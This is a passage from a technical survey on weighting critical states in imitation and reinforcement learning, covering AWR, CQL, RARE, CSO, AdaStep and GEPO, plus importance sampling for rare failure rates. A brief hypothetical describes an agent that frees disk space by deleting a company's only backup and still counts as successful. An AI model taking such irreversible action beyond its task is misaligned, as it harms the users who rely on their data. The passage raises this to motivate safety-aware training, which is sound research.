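VIPER's labels come from a teacher that is available throughout training. A developer who has only recordings, some of them bad, must instead do better than the demonstrator without straying far from what the recordings cover. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) derives the weight from this problem.

Let μ(a|s) be the probability that the demonstrator takes action a in state s, and let A(s, a) be the action's advantage over the demonstrator's average. The new policy π should have the highest possible average advantage while staying close to μ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ π log(π/μ), measures how far π is from μ and is zero when they are the same. Without this limit, the new policy could reach states where the recordings contain little information about which actions are good.

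A multiplier β turns the limit into a price for moving away from the demonstrator. In each state, the policy should then maximise

Σ π(a|s) A(s, a) − β Σ π(a|s) log[π(a|s)/μ(a|s)].

Setting the derivative with respect to each probability to zero, while keeping the total at 1, gives

log[π(a|s)/μ(a|s)] = A(s, a)/β + a constant,

so the best policy is

π*(a|s) = μ(a|s) × exp(A(s, a)/β) / Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. What remains is to train a network to match π*. The recorded actions already follow μ, so multiplying the cloning loss on each one by exp(A/β)/Z(s) produces the right target. Peng and colleagues leave out Z(s), so the weight becomes exp(A/β). A small β favours the best recorded actions strongly, and a very large one gives ordinary cloning.

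Keeping Z(s) makes the weights in every state average exactly 1, so the derived weighting gives no state more emphasis than any other. Dropping Z(s) gives some states more emphasis, but only those where the demonstrator's actions varied in quality.

Peng and colleagues' algorithm, AWR, alternates between two ordinary regressions. One predicts the total reward that follows each state, and the other trains the policy on weighted actions. Peng and colleagues cap the weights because they are exponential and can become very large. On fixed datasets of a million steps each, AWR produced policies at least as good as those that generated the data. An older method weights actions by exp(R/β), where R is the total reward that followed, so it favours any action taken in a state that usually leads to high reward. AWR corrects for this by subtracting the state's average from R, and it performed noticeably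 worse without that subtraction.

MARWIL, a 2018 method, uses the same kind of weight. *AWAC* (Nair, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) keeps the exponential weight but computes the advantage from a learned Q-function instead of from the rewards that followed in each recorded run. This makes better use of old data. On a simulated running task that started with 15 expert demonstrations and 100 worse ones, AWR and MARWIL learned about ten times more slowly than methods with a learned Q-function.

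All of these methods need rewards, which many recordings lack. *Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2024) trains a network to estimate the probability that a recorded action is better than what the current policy would do. The network learns from examples in which expert actions are assumed to be better than the current policy's, and random actions worse than any others. The recorded action's weight is the estimated probability, or zero if that is below one half. The weight reflects whether the action is better but not by how much, so an action that avoids a scratch can get as much weight as one that avoids a crash.

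### A perfect demonstrator gets no extra weight

Consider a state with two actions, where the right one has a Q-value of 0 and the wrong one −10. If the demonstrator is right 90% of the time, the state's average value is −1. With β = 1, the weights are:

| Demonstrator | Recorded action | Advantage | Advantage weight | Cost weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right 90% of the time | Right | +1 | 2.7 | 9 |
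| Right 90% of the time | Wrong | −9 | 0.0001 | 9 |
| Always right | Right | 0 | 1 | 10 |

The cost weight here is V(s) − min Q(s, a), with V(s) as the demonstrator's average value.

With advantage weighting, a policy that fits the fallible demonstrator's weighted data exactly would choose the wrong action about five times in a million, compared with one time in ten for the demonstrator. Cost weighting alone would not correct the demonstrator's mistakes, because it gives the right and wrong actions the same weight of 9 and so leaves their proportions unchanged. VIPER avoids this problem by relabelling every state with the teacher's choice, and AggreVaTe does so by recording a cost for each action.

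With the perfect demonstrator, the advantage is zero and the weight is 1, the same as in a state where nothing is at stake. Advantage weighting therefore gives the critical state no extra emphasis, while cost weighting does. At the delivery robot's crossing, an error costs a million times as much as elsewhere, so even with a perfect demonstrator, cost weighting would assign a weight of 1,000,000 at the crossing and 1 at every other step. The crossings would then make up about 91% of the total weight, although such heavy weights have side effects. With advantage weighting, they would make up 0.001%, as in ordinary cloning.

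Weighting mistakes by how much harm they would do requires information that error-free demonstrations don't contain. If nobody in the data ever drives in front of a train, the developer can't learn from the data how harmful that would be, and has to get this information from a simulator, a teacher's Q-values or human judgement.

Advantage weights also work poorly when stakes vary widely. Suppose the demonstrator is the original robot, with its 1% error rate. The right action at the crossing has an advantage of 10,000, so with β = 1 its weight would be e^10,000, far above any sensible cap. Setting β to 10,000 lowers that weight to 2.7, but then right and wrong actions at ordinary steps get almost identical weights.

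### When are a few critical states an advantage?

Offline reinforcement learning goes beyond a single round of weighting by improving the policy repeatedly, without new trials. It uses the recorded rewards to estimate Q-values for a better policy than the demonstrator's. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) shows that it can outperform cloning when only a few states are critical.

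They call a state *non-critical* if it has a large set of good actions, each satisfying

max Q*(s, a′) − Q*(s, a) ≤ ε/H,

while every other action loses about Δ(s). Here Q* assumes optimal play afterwards, ε is a small tolerance, and H is the effective length of the task. All other states are critical. This definition depends on how many actions are good, so it could classify the earlier "trapdoor" state, with three good actions and one terrible one, as non-critical. The "tightrope", with one good action out of four, would be critical.

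The condition is that no policy spends more than a share p of its time in critical states. With p = 1/H, or roughly one critical state per run, Kumar and colleagues prove that

shortfall of offline reinforcement learning ≲ shortfall of cloning,

where the shortfall is the expected reward lost relative to the optimal policy, and ≲ ignores constant factors.

The proof relies on strong simplifications. The recordings must visit each state as often as the optimal policy would, every action must appear in every state at least a minimum number of times, and the total reward of any run must stay below a fixed limit. The result applies to one algorithm and treats states as separate entries in a table, so it does not show how a neural network generalises. The requirement that every action appear is the hardest to meet in a high-stakes task, because someone must have recorded the catastrophic actions.

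The benefit also comes from the easy states, where offline reinforcement learning quickly learns from the rewards that many actions are good enough, whereas cloning uses its data to copy the demonstrator's exact choices. The two methods do equally well in critical states. The theorem is therefore a reason to use less data on routine steps, but it doesn't show that offline reinforcement learning makes fewer catastrophic errors.

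Kumar and colleagues then tested CQL, an offline method that deliberately underestimates the value of actions with little support in the data. On three simulated manipulation tasks, the success rates were:

| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL, untuned, expert data | CQL, tuned, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open and grasp | 33.2% | 22.8% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close, open and grasp | 17.4% | 20.0% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
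| Pick, place, open and grasp | 14.5% | 12.3% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

The noisy data came from a scripted expert with added errors and included failed attempts. Because the datasets were the same size, the large gains in the last column suggest that training on mistakes and their consequences helps more than training on extra perfect runs. Tuning mattered a great deal, but tuned CQL did not always beat cloning. On a door-opening task with human demonstrations, cloning succeeded 86.3% of the time and tuned CQL 79.1%.

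A single round of policy improvement, the kind that advantage weighting performs, did significantly worse than CQL on seven Atari games with noisy data. One likely reason is that the advantage measures how good a move is if the demonstrator plays the rest of the game. If the demonstrator usually wastes a good position, the move that reaches it looks mediocre.

### Weighting demonstrations on real robots

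Recent robotics work mostly uses proxies for the cost of a mistake, because Q-values are rarely available for real robots. *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses task progress. It trains a model to estimate from video how much of a task is complete, on a scale from 0 to 1, and weights each short chunk of a demonstration by how much the estimate rises. Chunks with a large rise get full weight, chunks where the estimate falls get none, and the rest get partial weight.

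They collected 200 hours of people folding T-shirts by remote control and used the data to fine-tune Pi0, a publicly released robot policy. As a simpler alternative to weighting, they also tried cloning only the demonstrations that took under two minutes, about 20 hours in all. The table shows successes in 12 attempts:

| Training | Flat shirt | Crumpled shirt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloning, all data | 1 | 0 |
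| Cloning, short demonstrations only | 7 | 0 |
| Progress weights from SARM | 10 | 8 |
| Progress weights from ReWiND, an older model | 6 | 3 |

The improvement over cloning all the data is far too large to be chance. But progress measures quality, not stakes, and the two can conflict. A delivery robot makes no progress while it waits for a train, so this rule would give waiting, the correct action at the crossing, at most half weight, and could give driving on full weight.

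Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond State-as-Action*, use a physical clue instead. When a person guides a robot to push in a plug, the plug meets resistance and the robot almost stops, but the person keeps commanding it forward. The gap between the commanded and actual positions shows when the robot has to keep pushing. Each frame's weight starts at 1 and rises if the gap persists, the effort changes, or the robot moves after a delay.

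Li and colleagues ran 380 trials on a real robot, comparing the weights with equal weighting of the same commands and with two other ways of choosing the training targets. Weighting raised the rate of complete insertions from 60.0% to 94.3% for a cable and from 33.3% to 73.3% for a pair of connectors. The success rate for moving a package, which involves no sustained pushing, rose only from 80.0% to 83.3%. One would expect this pattern if the weights pick out the decisive frames. However, the weights also increase the total loss, which can act like a higher learning rate, and Li and colleagues did not separate the two effects.

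Other methods give whole segments a weight of 0 or 1. *Good in Bad (GiB)* (Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues, 2026) is designed to keep the good parts of flawed demonstrations. It first identifies demonstrations whose actions, path and end point are consistent with the majority. It then divides every demonstration into subtasks, such as picking up an object or closing a drawer, measures how far each subtask is from the typical pattern in the consistent demonstrations, and removes a preset number of the most unusual ones.

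In four simulated tasks, this raised average success from 65% to 73%. On a real robot trained on 40 good and 20 deliberately flawed demonstrations, success on the full task rose from 15% to 70%. The robot result is hard to interpret because removing exactly the 20 flawed demonstrations gave no improvement, while an automatic filter that also works by discarding whole demonstrations reached 45%. Something besides the quality of the filtering probably affected these numbers.

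The method assumes that good demonstrations outnumber bad ones and that unusual behaviour is bad. The second assumption fails in rare critical states. In one coffee-making demonstration, the largest deviation was a useful recovery, when the robot nudged a fallen pod upright. If only one delivery run in 1,000 includes a crossing, stopping for a train would look unusual too, and the filter might remove it.

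### What if the value estimate is wrong?

An error in a weight changes how much a state counts in training but doesn't change the recorded actions. The most serious error is rating a critical state as harmless. VIPER samples states in proportion to their weights, so a state with an estimated gap of zero never appears in the training set. A minimum weight, such as the 1 that Li and colleagues start from, prevents this with little downside.

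Errors can also make ordinary states look critical, because the minimum of several noisy estimates tends to be too low. If 20 actions are equally good and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest estimate will be about 1.9 below the true value on average. The problem is likely to be worse in practice because a good teacher seldom takes the worst action, so that action's Q-value is estimated from very little data.

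With advantage weights, estimation errors change which actions the policy copies. If the advantage estimate for the wrong action in the two-action example is too high by 10, that action's weight rises from 0.0001 to 2.7, the same as the right action's. The policy then repeats the demonstrator's mistakes at their original rate.

Luck has a similar effect when the weight uses the rewards from a single run. Suppose that going at a junction gains 1 point nine times in ten and loses 10 points otherwise, for an average of −0.1, while waiting always earns 0. Waiting is slightly better, but with β = 1, the average weight on going is 0.9 × e¹ + 0.1 × e⁻¹⁰, or about 2.4 times the weight on waiting. This happens because the exponential increases the weight on lucky runs but can't reduce the weight on unlucky ones below zero. If the demonstrator did both equally often, the new policy would go 71% of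 the time. This bias towards risky actions is a serious flaw in high-stakes tasks, where a reckless action usually turns out fine.

A learned Q-function averages over luck, but its estimates can have other errors. Nair and colleagues explain that training sets each Q-value partly from the estimated value of the next action. If the policy would choose an action that the data don't cover, that estimate may be badly wrong, and the error spreads to earlier steps. Advantage weighting limits the damage because it trains the policy only on actions in the data.

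The T-shirt experiment gives some idea of how much the quality of the estimate matters. Of the two progress models, SARM correctly classified 35 of 36 robot runs as successes, partial successes or failures, and ReWiND 27. When ReWiND replaced SARM, successes fell from 10 to 6 out of 12 attempts on flat shirts and from 8 to 3 out of 12 on crumpled ones. Either drop could be due to chance, but both were in the same direction. On flat shirts, ReWiND's weights did no better than keeping only the short demonstrations.

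## How can reinforcement learning be concentrated on decisive steps?

Imitation learning can only reweight situations that somebody recorded. In reinforcement learning the agent generates its own data, so a developer can also change which situations it meets. Many reinforcement-learning methods adjust the policy in the direction

Σ over runs and steps: A_t × ∇ log π(a_t|s_t),

where ∇ log π(a_t|s_t) is the change to the network's parameters that makes action a_t more probable in state s_t, and A_t is the credit for that action, usually an estimate of its advantage. A developer can concentrate this sum on decisive steps by changing where runs start and what happens in them, by leaving steps out, or by adjusting A_t.

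Most of the methods below treat a step as decisive if it affects whether the agent completes its task. Such a step isn't necessarily dangerous, and an agent can do serious harm while completing a task, so most of the results are limited as evidence about safety.

### Restarting where the policy could do better

Training runs normally start at the beginning of the task, so an agent that keeps failing early gets little practice at anything later. Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages*, propose a method called RARE that restarts training from stored states. It repeats these steps:

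1. Start each run from a stored state or from one of the task's usual starting points.
2. Store states from the run that are unfamiliar, or where the network's value estimate jumps unexpectedly from one step to the next.
3. Every 10,000 runs, cut the archive down to a small, varied set and simulate the current policy many times from each state in it.
4. Estimate the *regret* in each state, and start more of the next runs where it is high.

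Regret is the gap between how well the best possible policy would do from a state and how well the current one does. The best policy is unknown, so RARE substitutes the best result from any earlier evaluation of a nearby state. If there is none, it uses a perfect score, which gives new states priority. A second version of RARE restarts from randomly chosen stored states and uses regret to decide which recorded steps to train on more often.

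Regret is a better guide to where to train than the failure rate, because every policy does badly in some states. A robot that has stalled on railway tracks will fail however much it practises there. To test this, Gros and colleagues built a map with narrow passages where even the best policy often fails. Without the regret estimate, the method spent too much training on those passages, and the resulting policy did significantly worse.

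The main test was Racetrack, in which a simulated car must reach a goal line without hitting a wall, though its attempts to accelerate or brake sometimes fail at random. On one map, RARE reached the goal in 74% of runs. Go-Explore, which restarts from the least-visited states, reached it in 65%, and ordinary deep Q-learning in 50%. RARE also did better on two harder maps but about the same on an easy one. In a grid world with a door and moving obstacles, deep Q-learning never found the goal, and Go-Explore found it less reliably than RARE. These averages include only trained agents that reached the goal at least once, so they may overstate the performance of a method whose training often fails completely.

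RARE finds large weaknesses more easily than small ones with severe consequences. During training on Racetrack, Gros and colleagues measured the chance of reaching the goal to within 0.05. The delivery robot errs at 1% of crossings, so its regret there would be about 0.01, well within that margin. An error loses a million points, so evaluating by total reward would make the crossing stand out, but it takes about 300 simulated runs from the crossing to have a 95% chance of seeing even one error. RARE also can't restart from a crossing that the robot has never reached.

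### Making rare events more frequent

A developer with a simulator can make rare situations occur more often during training. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008) do this for events that happen regardless of what the agent does, such as a broken link in a computer network or a gust of wind that rolls a robot over. They correct for the increased probability when learning.

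Let ε be the true probability of the event at a given step and ε̂ the probability in the simulator. Each simulated step then gets the weight

w = ε/ε̂ if the event happens, and (1 − ε)/(1 − ε̂) if it doesn't.

These are importance weights, which the next section covers in general. Frank and colleagues put them into *temporal-difference learning*, which estimates the value V of each state from the reward r at the next step and the estimated value of the state s′ that follows:

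V(s) ← V(s) + α[w(r + γV(s′)) − V(s)].

Here α is the learning rate and γ discounts later rewards. The simulator also adjusts ε̂ as it runs, so that the event's frequency matches its share of the state's total value.

For the delivery robot, crossings account for about 10 of the 11 points of expected loss, so this rule would put a crossing in about 91% of simulated runs. Each run with a crossing would have a weight of about 0.0011, and each run without one would have a weight of about 11. The average weighted loss would be about 11 points in both groups, which is the true average. Losses would still vary a great deal between individual runs, because the rule makes crossings more common but not the robot's mistakes at them, and only one crossing in 100 would end in a crash.

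Without the correction, the values would be correct for a world in which the event is common. A robot trained with gusts hundreds of times more frequent than in reality might learn to avoid an exposed ridge even when crossing it is worth the small risk. The correction matters less if the policy only has to learn what to do once the event has happened.

Frank and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true values, but their method only evaluates a fixed policy. It also requires the developer to know ε. For server failures in edge computing, *FIRE* (2022) applies the same kind of weights to Q-learning, which does learn a better policy.

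Ordinary temporal-difference learning may also work better for rare events than one might expect. According to *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction*, in tasks with a finite number of states, a least-squares form can reach a given relative accuracy with far less data than averaging the results of complete runs. It can combine what it learns about separate stretches of a path to a rare event, so it doesn't need many examples of the whole path.

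### Learning where a robot fails

Making an event more frequent works if the developer already knows which event to choose. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) instead train a small network to find the dangerous situations. They extend an automated-driving method that discards uncritical driving data.

They run the current policy in many scenarios, such as patches of uneven ground or pushes from different directions, and record which ones lead to failure. From these results, the *criticality model* learns to give each scenario a risk score C(s). The next round of training then draws scenarios with a probability that depends on the score. In the simplest case this is

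q(s) = (1 − ε) × C(s)/Σ C(s′) + ε/N,

where N is the number of candidate scenarios, and ε here is the share of draws that ignore the score. This share gives every scenario some chance of selection, including those the model wrongly rates as safe. He and colleagues then resample the collected data to roughly restore the original frequencies, and use it to train a copy of the policy as a specialist. When the robot runs, a gate uses the risk score to choose between the specialist and the original policy.

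The table shows failure rates for the original policy and two gated systems, one with a specialist trained on randomly chosen scenarios and one with a specialist trained on scenarios the model selected.

| Task | Original policy | Random scenarios | Selected scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four-legged robot on rough ground (simulated) | 0.0358% | 0.0338% | 0.0147% |
| Arm under random pushes (simulated) | 5.84% | 3.27% | 2.08% |
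| LIBERO manipulation tasks (simulated) | 1.87% | 1.68% | 1.40% |
| RoboTwin two-armed tasks (simulated) | 14.40% | 14.00% | 13.30% |
| Picking up and placing a banana (real robot) | 11.15% | 8.53% | 3.72% |

The four-legged robot is the closest case here to a rare-failure problem, since its original policy failed only 3.58 times in 10,000. Six rounds of guided training cut this to 2.43. He and colleagues then lowered the gate's threshold, which cut it to 1.47 without further training, so the threshold change accounts for almost half of the total reduction. The comparison with random scenarios is also uneven, because the two versions differed in training settings and amounts of data, and the random version had only three rounds. Its best result without a gate was 3.57.

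The pushed arm gives cleaner evidence. After 12 rounds with the same optimiser settings, and with the specialist in control throughout, the failure rate was 2.34% with selected scenarios and 3.36% with random ones. He et al. tested each policy 25,000 times on each of two tasks, so sampling noise can't explain the gap. The banana result is much weaker because it comes from 50 weighted trials that carry about as much information as 12 ordinary ones.

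Concentrating on critical scenarios can also make a policy worse elsewhere. The LIBERO specialist failed 2.13% of the time on its own, more often than the original policy, and the RoboTwin specialist failed 16.30% of the time. The specialists beat the original policy only when combined with the gate. He and colleagues reproduced the trade-off in a toy classification problem with a fixed batch of 110 examples. They trained one network on ten critical regions and one ordinary region, and another on one critical region and ten ordinary ones. On the nine critical regions missing from the second network's training data, the first network was right 77.2% of the time and the second 45.4%. On ordinary cases, the first was right 70.8% of the time and the second 92.4%.

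This suggests that a developer should look for many different critical situations rather than repeat a few, and keep a good supply of ordinary ones. Resampling can't make up for ordinary scenarios that the developer never collected.

### Which step deserves the blame?

Language-model agents usually get a single reward at the end of a run, 1 for success and 0 for failure. A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), runs the agent several times on the same task and gives every step in a run the credit

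A = (reward of the run − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

If two of eight runs succeed, GRPO assigns an advantage of +1.73 to every step in those two and −0.58 to every step in the other six. A failed run may contain 20 sensible steps and one bad search query, but GRPO penalizes them all equally.

One approach is to exclude most of the model's text from the training update. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* for models that solve mathematics problems by writing out their reasoning. At each token (a word or part of a word), they measured the entropy of the model's probabilities for what to write next. Most tokens had low entropy because the preceding text largely determined them. A minority had high entropy, and at these points the reasoning could go in different directions.

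They then used only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in the update. Compared with updating on all tokens using DAPO, a method similar to GRPO, this did not lower the average score of an 8-billion-parameter model across six benchmarks. It raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score by 7.71 points to 63.5 on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and by 11.04 points to 56.7 on the 2025 AIME. Training on the other 80% of tokens instead sharply reduced the model's entropy, so it explored fewer alternatives.

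Like the entropy scores described earlier, this method can miss confident mistakes. If the model writes a destructive command with high confidence, that command may fall in the 80% excluded from the update.

Qi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *STAPO*, also point out that an agent's action may have high entropy because many actions are reasonable or because the agent has lost track of its task. They score each action by how many standard deviations its entropy is above or below the average for actions sampled in the same state. In a simulated household and a simulated online shop, steps with unusually high or low scores were consistently worse than the rest. Comparing entropy within a state therefore seems more useful for finding bad actions than comparing it between states.

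### Checking whether another action would have worked

The 80/20 result inspired a more direct test for agents. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, search failed runs for a step where a different action leads to success. Their method, Critical Step Optimization (CSO), works as follows:

1. Run the agent on training tasks and keep the runs that fail.
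2. At each step, ask a stronger model for five alternative actions.
3. Have a judge model score the original action and the alternatives from 0 to 1. Keep the step if the original scores below 0.45 and at least one alternative scores above 0.65.
4. Substitute each high-scoring alternative and let the agent itself finish the task.
5. If it succeeds, save the alternative a⁺ and the original action a⁻ as a pair.

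Training on the pairs uses a standard method, direct preference optimisation, which minimises

−log σ(β log[π(a⁺|s)/π_ref(a⁺|s)] − β log[π(a⁻|s)/π_ref(a⁻|s)]).

Here π_ref is the policy before training, β controls how far the new policy can move from it, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the better action becomes more probable relative to the worse one. Because the agent finishes each run itself, it doesn't learn to take a clever first step that it can't follow up.

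Li and colleagues trained an agent with 8 billion parameters, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet as both the stronger model and the judge. They tested it on 103 text questions from GAIA, which require several steps of research and tool use, and on 100 web-research questions from XBench-DeepSearch. The scores were:

| Further training | GAIA | XBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.9% | 23% |
| Imitate the agent's own successful runs (RFT) | 34.9% | 20% |
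| Prefer an expert's whole runs to the agent's failed ones (ETO) | 38.9% | 22% |
| Use the judge's scores at every step (Step-DPO) | 38.9% | 25% |
| Prefer steps from successful runs to steps from failed ones (IPR) | 44.6% | 24% |
| CSO | 49.5% | 29% |

On GAIA, CSO answered about 14 more questions correctly than the original agent and about five more than IPR. The first difference is convincing, but the second could easily be noise, even though the scores come from three runs.

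Checking the outcome matters more than the judge's opinion. Without the outcome check (step 4), the method produced 4,126 pairs and scored 43.6% on GAIA. With it, the method scored 49.5% using only 671 pairs. Skipping the judge and checking every alternative gave 1,967 pairs and 48.5%, so the judge mainly saves work. Li and colleagues say that CSO needs supervision at only 16% of steps. Since 671 is 16% of 4,126, this figure may be the share of the judge's candidates that passed the check, rather than the share of all steps.

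A successful substitution doesn't prove that the original action caused the failure, because the agent might also have succeeded on a second try with that action. Suppose the agent has a one-in-five chance of completing the task from a certain point, whatever it does there. If five alternatives are checked, there is a 67% chance that at least one succeeds by luck. Rerunning the original action several times would expose many of these false positives. The nested sampling of Chen and colleagues, described earlier, makes this kind of comparison, but it takes more computation.

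### Giving less credit when luck decides

GiGPO, a 2025 method, adds step-level credit to GRPO without any extra runs. When several runs of a task pass through the same state, it compares how well each one went from there. Every step then gets

A = A_run + w × A_step,

where A_run is GRPO's credit, A_step compares runs from the same state, and w is a fixed number. Rewards lose value with each step of delay, so a quick success counts for more than a slow one.

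*AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how GiGPO can assign misleading credit to individual steps. In a simulated online shop, two runs correctly selected the flavour the customer asked for. One finished in 8 steps, while the other went back to the search results and took 23. GiGPO gave the identical click a total credit of +3.33 in the short run and −1.51 in the long one. In a household task, the agent had to cool a pot, but in four runs it washed the pot instead. One of those runs eventually succeeded for other reasons, and GiGPO gave its useless washing step +4.13.

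AdaStep replaces the fixed w with one for each state. Wang and colleagues ask which w brings the noisy estimate w × A_step as close as possible, in average squared error, to the action's true advantage A*. The answer is the average of A_step × A* divided by the average of A_step². If the runs are independent samples, this equals

w(s) = Var over a of Q(s, a) / Var(R | s),

where R is the total reward after the state. It is the share of the variation in reward that the choice of action explains, from the same split of the variance that Karino and colleagues used. If one action always succeeds and the other always fails, w is 1. If two equally common actions succeed 60% and 40% of the time, w is only 0.01/0.25, or 0.04. In the shopping example, the two credits for the same click became 1.07 and 0.35.

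Wang and colleagues tested three models on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks), WebShop (the online shop) and ScienceWorld (simulated science experiments), with three training runs each. AdaStep scored higher than GiGPO in every comparison, by 0.54 to 9.36 points. For the 7-billion-parameter model, success rose from 92.7% to 97.7% on familiar kinds of ALFWorld task and from 77.6% to 82.4% on WebShop. The largest gain was on ScienceWorld with the smallest model, from about 21% to 30%. Several of the smaller gains are within the variation between training runs, but the improvement is probably real because AdaStep did better every time.

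The formula requires at least two different actions in a state and at least two results for each action. When there are too few of either, AdaStep sets w to 1, which keeps the step-level credit despite its noise. This worked better than ignoring that credit.

Shrinking the credit makes it harder for the agent to learn to avoid rare harms. Suppose one action is safe, another causes a million-point loss 1% of the time, and the agent chooses each half the time. The dangerous action is worse by 10,000 points on average, yet w is only about 0.005, because whether the loss occurs on any given run depends largely on luck. The low value is appropriate, since a single run provides little evidence about which action is better. But to teach the agent the difference, a developer has to collect many more runs from that state or estimate the risk in some other way.

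### Using a map of visited states

Yuan, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-Enhanced Policy Optimization in LLM Agent Training*, look for bottlenecks instead. Their method, GEPO, combines the runs of a task into a graph in which each point is a state and each link is a move between states. It merges states whose descriptions have nearly the same meaning. A state's criticality is its *betweenness*, which measures how often the shortest paths between other states pass through it, multiplied by how closely its description matches the task. The credit for a step is then

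A = A_run × (1 + β × criticality of the next state),

with criticality scaled to lie between 0 and 1. GEPO also discounts rewards less steeply when the agent moves towards more critical states.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, GEPO succeeded on 96.3% of ALFWorld tasks and 82.5% of WebShop tasks. The strongest earlier method, HGPO, reached 95.2% and 79.3%, though the ALFWorld difference is within the variation between training runs. On seven sets of questions that require web searches, GEPO averaged 51.0% and GiGPO 47.2%. Removing the step-level multiplier lowered GEPO's scores on the three benchmarks to 81.4%, 68.3% and 41.2%. Training took about 35% longer than with GiGPO.

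A bottleneck is a place that many paths share, which may have little to do with how much the choice of action matters there. For example, every route may pass through a hallway where it is almost impossible for the agent to go wrong. A disaster that ends the run, by contrast, has a betweenness of zero because no path continues beyond it, so GEPO would give the step into it no extra emphasis.

AdaStep and GEPO reach almost the same success rate on WebShop with the same base model, although they define decisive steps in unrelated ways. A higher benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the steps that matter. Some of the gain may come simply from giving different steps different amounts of credit.

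### What if the agent succeeds and still does harm?

All of these language-model experiments reward task success, and the worst outcome is a wrong answer or an unfinished task. When Li and colleagues sorted a sample of the critical steps their judge had flagged, the largest groups were poor tool calls (26.1%) and reasoning errors (25.1%). These mistakes are worth fixing in a research assistant, but the method does not distinguish a wasted search from an irreversible action.

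Suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space, and the agent deletes the only backup of the company's records. The task succeeds, so GRPO gives positive credit to every step, including the deletion. CSO skips the run because it starts only from failed runs. A similar problem arises in robotics if every failure gets the same label. In the banana task, a model trained only on success and failure labels would not learn that hitting a bystander is worse than dropping the banana.

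The obvious remedy is to measure a different outcome. RARE accepts any quantity that a developer can estimate by simulation, including the probability of a particular kind of harm. A version of CSO could start from harmful runs instead of failed ones and look for the step where another action would have prevented the harm.

Even a good formula for assigning credit can't identify the steps that lead to harm if none of the sampled runs contains harm. If an agent does serious harm in one run in 10,000, about 99.84% of groups of 16 runs will contain no harmful outcome, so the developer first has to start runs in states where harm is possible, such as a file system with a single backup.

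Even there, a fairly careful agent may almost never take the harmful action. A developer with a realistic sandbox could reverse CSO's substitution by inserting the harmful action into a good run and recording what follows. The resulting pair would contrast the safe action with a mistake the agent has not yet made.

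## How can a very small failure probability be estimated?

After training, a developer still needs to know how often the finished policy fails. The simplest method is *plain sampling*, in which the developer runs the policy n times under ordinary conditions and reports the share of runs that fail. If the true failure probability is μ, the estimate's variance is μ(1 − μ)/n. Its relative error, meaning its standard deviation divided by μ, is about 1/√(nμ) when μ is small. A relative error of 10% therefore takes about 100/μ runs, enough to see about 100 failures, as Owen (2018) points out in *Monte Carlo*.

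The delivery robot crashes in one run in 100,000, so measuring its crash rate this accurately would take 10 million runs, or a billion steps. The 300,000 crash-free runs calculated earlier would only give an upper bound on the rate, and the true rate could be just below that bound or a thousand times lower.

### The importance sampling identity

Importance sampling makes failures more common in the test and then corrects for it. Let x stand for everything that can vary between runs, and let p(x) be its probability in ordinary operation. Let f(x) be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it doesn't. The failure probability is

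μ = Σ p(x) f(x).

Now choose another distribution q(x), the *proposal*, and both multiply and divide each term by it:

μ = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × f(x).

This is an average over runs drawn from q. The tester can therefore draw n cases from q, run the policy on each, and compute

estimate = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) f(xᵢ), where w(x) = p(x)/q(x).

The ratio w(x) is the *importance weight*. If the proposal makes a particular failure 500 times more common, each occurrence counts as 1/500 of a failure.

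The estimate is right on average if q(x) is above zero wherever p(x)f(x) is above zero, so the proposal must be able to produce every failure that could happen in ordinary operation. It can leave out safe runs because they add nothing to the sum.

The variance of the estimate is

(1/n) × [Σ p(x)² f(x)/q(x) − μ²].

The variance drops to zero if q(x) = p(x)f(x)/μ, a proposal that draws only failures, in the same relative proportions as under p. Every weight would then equal μ, and a single run would give the exact answer. Nobody can build this proposal without already knowing μ, but it is the ideal to aim for. The main danger is that a failure fairly common under p is nearly absent from q, because dividing by q(x) then makes the variance enormous.

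### Ten million runs or 20,000

Suppose the tester starts half of the delivery robot's runs with a crossing, instead of one in 1,000. A run with a crossing gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and a run without one gets 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. The robot still errs at 1% of crossings, so 0.5% of the test runs end in a crash. The average weighted result is 0.005 × 0.002 = 0.00001, which is the true crash rate.

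The variance of one weighted result is 0.005 × 0.002² − 0.00001², or about 2 × 10⁻⁸. For a relative error of 10%, the average over all runs must have a variance of 10⁻¹², so the tester needs about 20,000 runs, 1/500 of the number plain sampling needs.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance in a way that makes this easier to see:

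(relative error)² = (1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r].

Here r is the share of test runs that fail, and D measures how uneven the weights are among those failures (their variance divided by their squared mean). For the robot, r is 0.005 and D is zero, because every crash has the same weight. The formula gives 19,900 runs, which would contain about 100 crashes. So importance sampling reduces the number of runs the tester needs here, but not the number of failures. If the weights were uneven, the tester would need more runs and more failures.

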